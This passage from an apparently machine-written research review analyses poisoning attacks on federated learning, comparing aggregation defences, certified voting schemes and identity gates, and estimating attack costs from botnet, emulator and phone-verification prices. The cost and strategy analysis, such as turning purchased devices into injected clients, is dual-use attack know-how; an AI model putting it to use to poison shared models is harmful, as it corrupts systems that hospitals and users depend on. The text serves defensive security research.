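Plain averaging weights hospitals by the number of records they declare, so the largest ones can do the most harm. The insiders in this test declared their true sizes, but an attacker could claim more records. The median ignores size and lost no accuracy, since the two insiders were well under half of the ten hospitals. With the gate in place, it also kept an AUC of 0.893 when 5, 10 or 15 injected clients tried to join. The study therefore recommends the gate followed by a robust rule such as the median.

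The study did not test insiders and injected clients together. If the gate works, adding injected clients changes nothing because the registry rejects them. A more serious gap is that the insiders only flipped labels. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single compromised one gives the attacker a malicious rate of 10%. At that rate, the fitted updates of Mozaffari and colleagues lowered a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by about 43 points under the median, without any fake clients. The gate prevents an attacker from turning one compromised hospital into many clients, which is the central step of the hybrid attack, but in a small federation the attacker may not need that step.

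### Why the rules survive 33% here and fail at 10% elsewhere

At a malicious rate of 10%, the hybrid attack lowered the accuracy of CIFAR10 models by at least 35 points under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. In the hospital study, models using related rules lost almost no accuracy at more than three times that rate.

The main reason is probably the attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes label-flipping attacks as weak because the clients still follow the protocol, which limits how far their gradients can stray from the honest average. The paper proves such a limit for a simple classifier and finds the same behaviour when training neural networks. The hybrid attacker's method, DYN-OPT, produces updates that are not limited in this way.

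The hospital model was also easier to defend. It reached its best AUC within the first ten rounds, before the attack began, so the rules only had to protect a model that had already learned the task. The hybrid attack must have started much earlier, because some of the CIFAR10 models never did better than guessing. The hospital model also has only 4,225 parameters, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each one adds up to about 20 standard deviations along a single direction, far less than in a large network. Since all clients took part in every round, random selection could not raise the malicious share above 33%.

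Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attack alone. Running DYN-OPT with five injected clients in the same hospital federation would show this. Tertulino and his co-authors accept that their attacks understate the weakness of robust rules. They also used only three seeds for label flipping. Their ten hospitals were cut from one hospital system, so they may resemble one another more than independent hospitals would.

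How closely the hospitals resemble one another could affect which aggregation rule works best. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging has a better error bound than robust rules under label flipping if clients' data differ enough. In the hospital study, averaging did much worse than the median, with an AUC of 0.741 against 0.883 at 33%. The simulated hospitals may not have differed enough for the theorem to apply. FoolsGold failed because the hospitals resembled one another more than the noisy fakes did, which supports this explanation.

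### Voting among separately trained models

Another family of defences gives a guarantee about the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, divide the clients into groups according to a scrambled version (a hash) of their user IDs, train a separate model for each group, and let the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, whatever it sends. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. With m malicious clients, the prediction is therefore safe if

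m ≤ (votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up)/2,

with a small correction for ties. If 380 of 500 models read a digit as a 7 and 80 read it as a 1, the gap is 300 and no attack by 149 clients can change the answer. Cao and his co-authors prove that this limit can't be improved without further assumptions about how the groups train.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote provably classifies correctly whatever m malicious clients do. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups and handwritten digits spread evenly over the clients, FLCert had a certified accuracy of 81% against any attack by 100 malicious clients. Each model learns from only two clients on average, so the vote is less accurate than a single shared model when nobody attacks.

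The guarantee covers a fixed number of malicious clients, but an attacker who can inject clients decides how many there are. The limit is 250 even if all 500 models agree. With 1,000 honest clients, an attacker reaches that limit at a malicious rate of 20%. The attack can still fail past the limit, because fake clients cannot choose their groups and some will land in the same one. If the hash spreads them at random, an attacker needs about 350 to reach half of the groups. But an attacker who can add 250 clients can probably add 350. Xie and colleagues make the same objection to certified defences in general, and their 240 fake clients reduced FLCert's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level of random guessing.

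Better grouping raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) places clients with different kinds of data in the same group, so that each model is trained on more of the task. In a test with 100 clients, each holding 50 images of just two digits, the method formed 20 groups and kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert's random groups. Accuracy stayed above 60% with up to nine, compared with three. Ten malicious clients can reach half of the groups, and with that many, CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than random grouping in tests with real backdoor attacks. It also sorts clients by their first updates, which gives a malicious client some influence over which group it joins.

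An identity gate could provide the cap that these certificates need. If ten credentialed hospitals each trained their own model and all ten models agreed about a patient, four corrupt hospitals could not change the result, even with updates fitted to the defence. The hospitals would give up most of the benefit of training together, although in this study that benefit was only about 0.02 in AUC. Such a gate is practical for hospitals because public authorities already license them. Consumer systems have no comparable list of legitimate phones and must rely on weaker checks, such as attestation that a device is genuine.

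## What such an attack costs and which systems are exposed

If a system doesn't verify clients' identities, the share of malicious clients depends on how many the attacker can afford. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate what each attack would cost against a hypothetical service that predicts traffic from street cameras. In their example, the attacker buys hijacked devices for $1 each from the operator of a botnet, a network of infected machines under one party's control. Only 1% of the devices run the target application and hold real data, and the operator doesn't know which ones.

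An attacker who wants c compromised clients must therefore buy about 100c devices. In a hybrid attack the others are still useful, because the attacker can install the application on them and fill them with synthetic data. If the attack needs m malicious clients in total, it costs

max(100c, m) dollars.

For a 10% malicious rate on CIFAR10, 112 blind fake clients cost $112. One compromised client and 110 injected ones cost $111. The price rises to $300 with three compromised clients and $500 with five. Using only compromised clients takes 100 of them and costs $10,000.

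These prices are averages, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. A batch of 111 random devices has only a 67% chance of including one that runs the application, and raising that to 95% takes 299 devices. But the formula also leaves the purchased devices without real data unused. Someone who buys 500 devices to find five with real data could turn the other 495 into injected clients and reach a malicious rate of 33% for the same $500. The $10,000 buyer could reach 92%. Full compromise is a useful benchmark for damage, but a buyer in this market would not choose it.

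### Changing the two assumptions

Changing the price per device changes every total in proportion, so the ranking stays the same. At $25 per device, the hybrid attack with one compromised client costs $2,775 and full compromise costs $250,000, still about 90 times as much. The share of devices that run the application matters more, as the next table shows for a 10% malicious rate and $1 per device.

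| Devices running the application | Blind fakes only | Hybrid, 1 compromised client | Hybrid, 5 compromised clients | All malicious clients compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $112 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $112 | $111 | $500 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $112 | $111 | $111 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $112 | $111 | $111 | $100 |

If few devices run the application, the attacker spends nearly all the money on finding real data, and the hybrid attack costs several times as much as the blind one. If more than about 90% of devices run it, full compromise is cheapest, because injection increases the total number of clients and taking over existing ones does not.

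The 1% figure looks high for a system with only 1,000 clients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), four botnets had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, mostly video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. Even if all 1,000 clients were among them, they would make up only 0.03% of the infected devices. An attacker buying those devices at random would then pay about $3,000 to get one client and $15,000 to get five. The share could be closer to 1% in a botnet concentrated on the camera model that the clients use.

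### What hijacked devices and fake accounts sell for

Recent evidence doesn't settle whether the $1 price is accurate either. The security company Kaspersky (2024) found botnets on sale for $99 to $10,000 and for hire at $30 to $4,800 a month, but these prices are for whole botnets of differing size and quality. In a May 2025 case, the U.S. Department of Justice described a website that advertised more than 7,000 proxies, many of them hijacked routers, by subscription for $9.95 to $110 a month. A proxy only lets the customer send traffic through someone else's device. A hybrid attacker also has to read the device's data and run software on it, which should cost more.

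One step in the cost model, putting a chosen application on thousands of hijacked devices, is apparently an existing line of business. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that people behind Kimwolf, one of the four botnets, made money from app installs as well as from selling proxy traffic. Kimwolf had infected large numbers of unofficial Android TV boxes.

An attacker may not need hijacked devices for the injected clients, since free emulators can run many fake phones on one machine. If the service asks each new client for a phone number, the attacker can buy one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracks the daily price of text-message verifications in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States,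 $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute high prices such as Japan's to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules.

With American phone numbers, 112 blind fakes would cost about $29. A hybrid attack with one compromised client would cost about $129, including the $100 the study assumes for finding the real client. The hybrid attack would then cost more than four times as much as the blind one instead of a dollar less, though still far less than full compromise. In Japan, the blind attack would cost about $552 and the hybrid attack about $642.

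Some purchased verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying them as virtual, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At a 21% success rate, each working account costs almost five times as much as it would if every verification worked, but almost anyone could still afford 112 of them.

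These prices exclude the attacker's labor costs. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need a skilled team to reverse-engineer the training software and keep up with its changes. For an attack on a small system, the team's wages could easily exceed the price of the clients.

### The case that real malicious rates are tiny

Shejwalkar and his co-authors, two of them at Google, argue that research on poisoning has assumed attackers who control an impossibly large share of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only alter training data and 0.01% for one who can write updates directly. Even 0.01% of Gboard's clients would be 100,000 phones.

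They estimate that a physical phone costs about $25, not counting the work of unlocking its software. An attacker could instead rent a large undetected botnet or build one through a popular app, but either would have to evade anti-malware tools. They add that a team with that much access could make money more directly from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

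At these rates, the attacks they tested reduced the accuracy of models protected by Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding by at most one percentage point. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most losses stayed below one point. In a 5,000-round run at 0.1%, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points under norm bounding. Since norm bounding needs much less computation and protected the models about as well, they question whether operators need anything more elaborate.

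They also conclude that plain averaging is safer than its reputation, and here their case is weaker. Averaging survived because the server drew so few clients that most rounds contained no malicious one. With 50 clients per round and a rate of 0.01%, a malicious client takes part in one round in 200. But the same paper mentions production systems that draw up to 5,000 clients, and about 39% of those rounds would include at least one malicious client, which is enough to corrupt an average. (The paper is also inconsistent about the damage at 0.01% on FEMNIST, giving a loss of ten points in one passage and about two in another.)

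Khan and colleagues later repeated the test on a larger scale, with text from about 300,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. The server drew 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds and used plain averaging. The STAT-OPT attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, which would require taking over about 60,000 devices. It had no effect when fewer than 2% were malicious, though another passage puts this threshold at 5%. But STAT-OPT was designed to evade robust rules, and an attacker facing a plain average could simply send enormous updates.

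But a later attack, PoisonedFL, broke most of the defences in its CIFAR-10 tests with 4.8% of clients malicious, by pushing the model in one direction for thousands of rounds. The 5,000-round test at 0.1% predates PoisonedFL, so it doesn't show whether this approach would work at very low rates.

The hybrid attack relies on fake clients, which Shejwalkar and his co-authors assume production systems already keep out. They say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. Their limits therefore apply only to compromised clients. Mozaffari and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, accept that attackers cannot inject large numbers of clients into Gboard or Siri, and aim their attack at less protected systems. They tested no rate below 5%. At that rate, the hybrid attacker with the fewest compromised clients (one on CIFAR10,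 four on FEMNIST) lowered accuracy by at least nine points for the CIFAR10 models but less than four for the FEMNIST models. The two papers report compatible accuracy results but disagree about how many systems can keep fake clients out.

### Coordinating the malicious clients

*XFED* argues that even an attacker who has hijacked enough devices would struggle to coordinate them. To control 20% of a million clients, the attacker must keep 200,000 devices in touch with a command server while they join and leave training unpredictably. Firewalls may detect the traffic, and if defenders find the server, the whole attack stops.

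The operators of the four botnets disrupted in 2026 kept control of more than three million devices, and one botnet alone issued over 200,000 attack commands, so central control on this scale is possible. But investigators then seized the domains and servers that carried the commands, exploiting the weakness that *XFED* describes. The commands were also simpler than those a poisoning attack would need. They told devices to flood a target with traffic, whereas a malicious client must return a fresh update for the current model before the round closes.

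Injected clients avoid most of this trouble because they can all run on the attacker's own machines. The few compromised devices have to supply their data only once, before the attack begins, so the attack loses little if they then drop out. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that emulators make fake clients cheap, but object that the clients must still get past verification. Their own attack removes the need for communication but still requires infecting a large share of the real clients, which is harder.

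### Phone services, consortia and open networks

Large phone services can require device attestation, in which the phone proves that its hardware is genuine and its software unmodified. An emulator should fail this check. Requiring a phone number would be a much weaker barrier. To reach a 5% malicious rate in a service with a billion clients, an attacker needs about 53 million injected clients. Verifying their phone numbers at the American price would cost roughly $14 million, which a government could afford. If attestation forces the attacker to use real phones at $25 each, the cost rises to about $1.3 billion.

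Compromising existing phones avoids that cost, and *XFED* describes how this might work against a service like Gboard. Malware hidden in an app or a software update would wait until the phone takes part in training, then alter the model update before the phone sends it. The scenario is hypothetical, and the precedents cited, such as the Android malware families Triada and Joker, show that attackers can secretly control phones, but not that they can control a fifth of the phones in a billion-phone service. For these systems, a small number of compromised clients is a more realistic threat than a hybrid attack.

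Consortia of banks or hospitals are harder for an attacker to enter but easier to damage from inside. Shejwalkar and his co-authors consider model poisoning impractical there, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay hidden throughout training. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, which are brief and only steal information. However, the first step of a hybrid attack requires only a brief theft. The membership list stops the second step, especially if each member must present a credential, as in the hospital federation.

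The remaining danger is a member whose systems an attacker controls for longer. In a second article on Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes a researcher saying that an infected device inside a company can give criminals a foothold in its network. They would still need much more access to control the training software. But in a small group, one compromised member may be enough, so the attack would need no coordination. *XFED* dismisses coordinated attacks on consortia as unrealistic, but this objection doesn't cover an attack through a single member.

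Tests of data poisoning in consortia have also given different results. Shejwalkar and colleagues found it completely ineffective, even against plain averaging, when the attacker acts through the customers or patients whose data the organisations collect. But plain averaging did badly in the hospital study, where the attacker controlled whole hospitals. The first result therefore doesn't show that a consortium is safe from a corrupt or compromised member.

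Open networks are the most exposed. In their preprint, Mozaffari and colleagues associate blind fakes with insecure training platforms and with social networks, where fake accounts are already common, and hybrid attacks with systems of cameras and routers. Account prices support the claim about social networks. Verifying an account cost an average of $0.10 worldwide for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, though it cost $1.02 for WhatsApp. If anyone can join with such an account, an attacker can control almost any share of the clients in a small system.

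Cameras and routers are also an easy source of real data, because criminals have already infected millions of them. A network that trains on public material is even more exposed, because the attacker can collect similar data without compromising any clients. The cost of injection still grows with the number of honest clients, so a large open network has some protection that a new one with a thousand members lacks.

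### What defence papers leave untested

Operators of exposed systems have to rely on published claims about which defences work, and many of those claims are based on easy tests. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences from leading venues. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits on which even a 20% malicious rate barely hurts the trimmed mean. Around half gave all clients similar data, and about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels. Only 24% tested a system with very many clients.

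These choices can reverse a result. When Khan and colleagues made small changes to the data, FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST and on a set of clothing images, but missed all of them on FEMNIST. The varied handwriting in FEMNIST spread out the honest updates, which made malicious ones harder to detect. Accuracy also depends on the attack. With very uneven clothing data, a model protected by the trimmed mean kept 59% accuracy under STAT-OPT and 51% under the stronger DYN-OPT.

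Some shortcuts can make the defence look worse. About 40% of the papers used a slow training method, which gives the attacker more rounds to do harm. In one published test on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When Khan and colleagues trained the same task with a faster method in 50 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%.

A claim of robustness therefore applies to the data, attack and malicious rate tested, and is weak evidence about a hybrid attacker unless the test included one. A test for an open network would need data spread unevenly across clients, malicious updates fitted to the defence, and a malicious rate based on the price of joining. A defence that keeps average accuracy high may still fail clients with unusual data, and only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients. The hybrid experiments used uneven data and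 fitted updates, but they didn't report results for individual clients either. They also covered only images and at most 3,400 real clients, so neither their losses nor the defence papers' successes can be assumed to carry over to a large language service.
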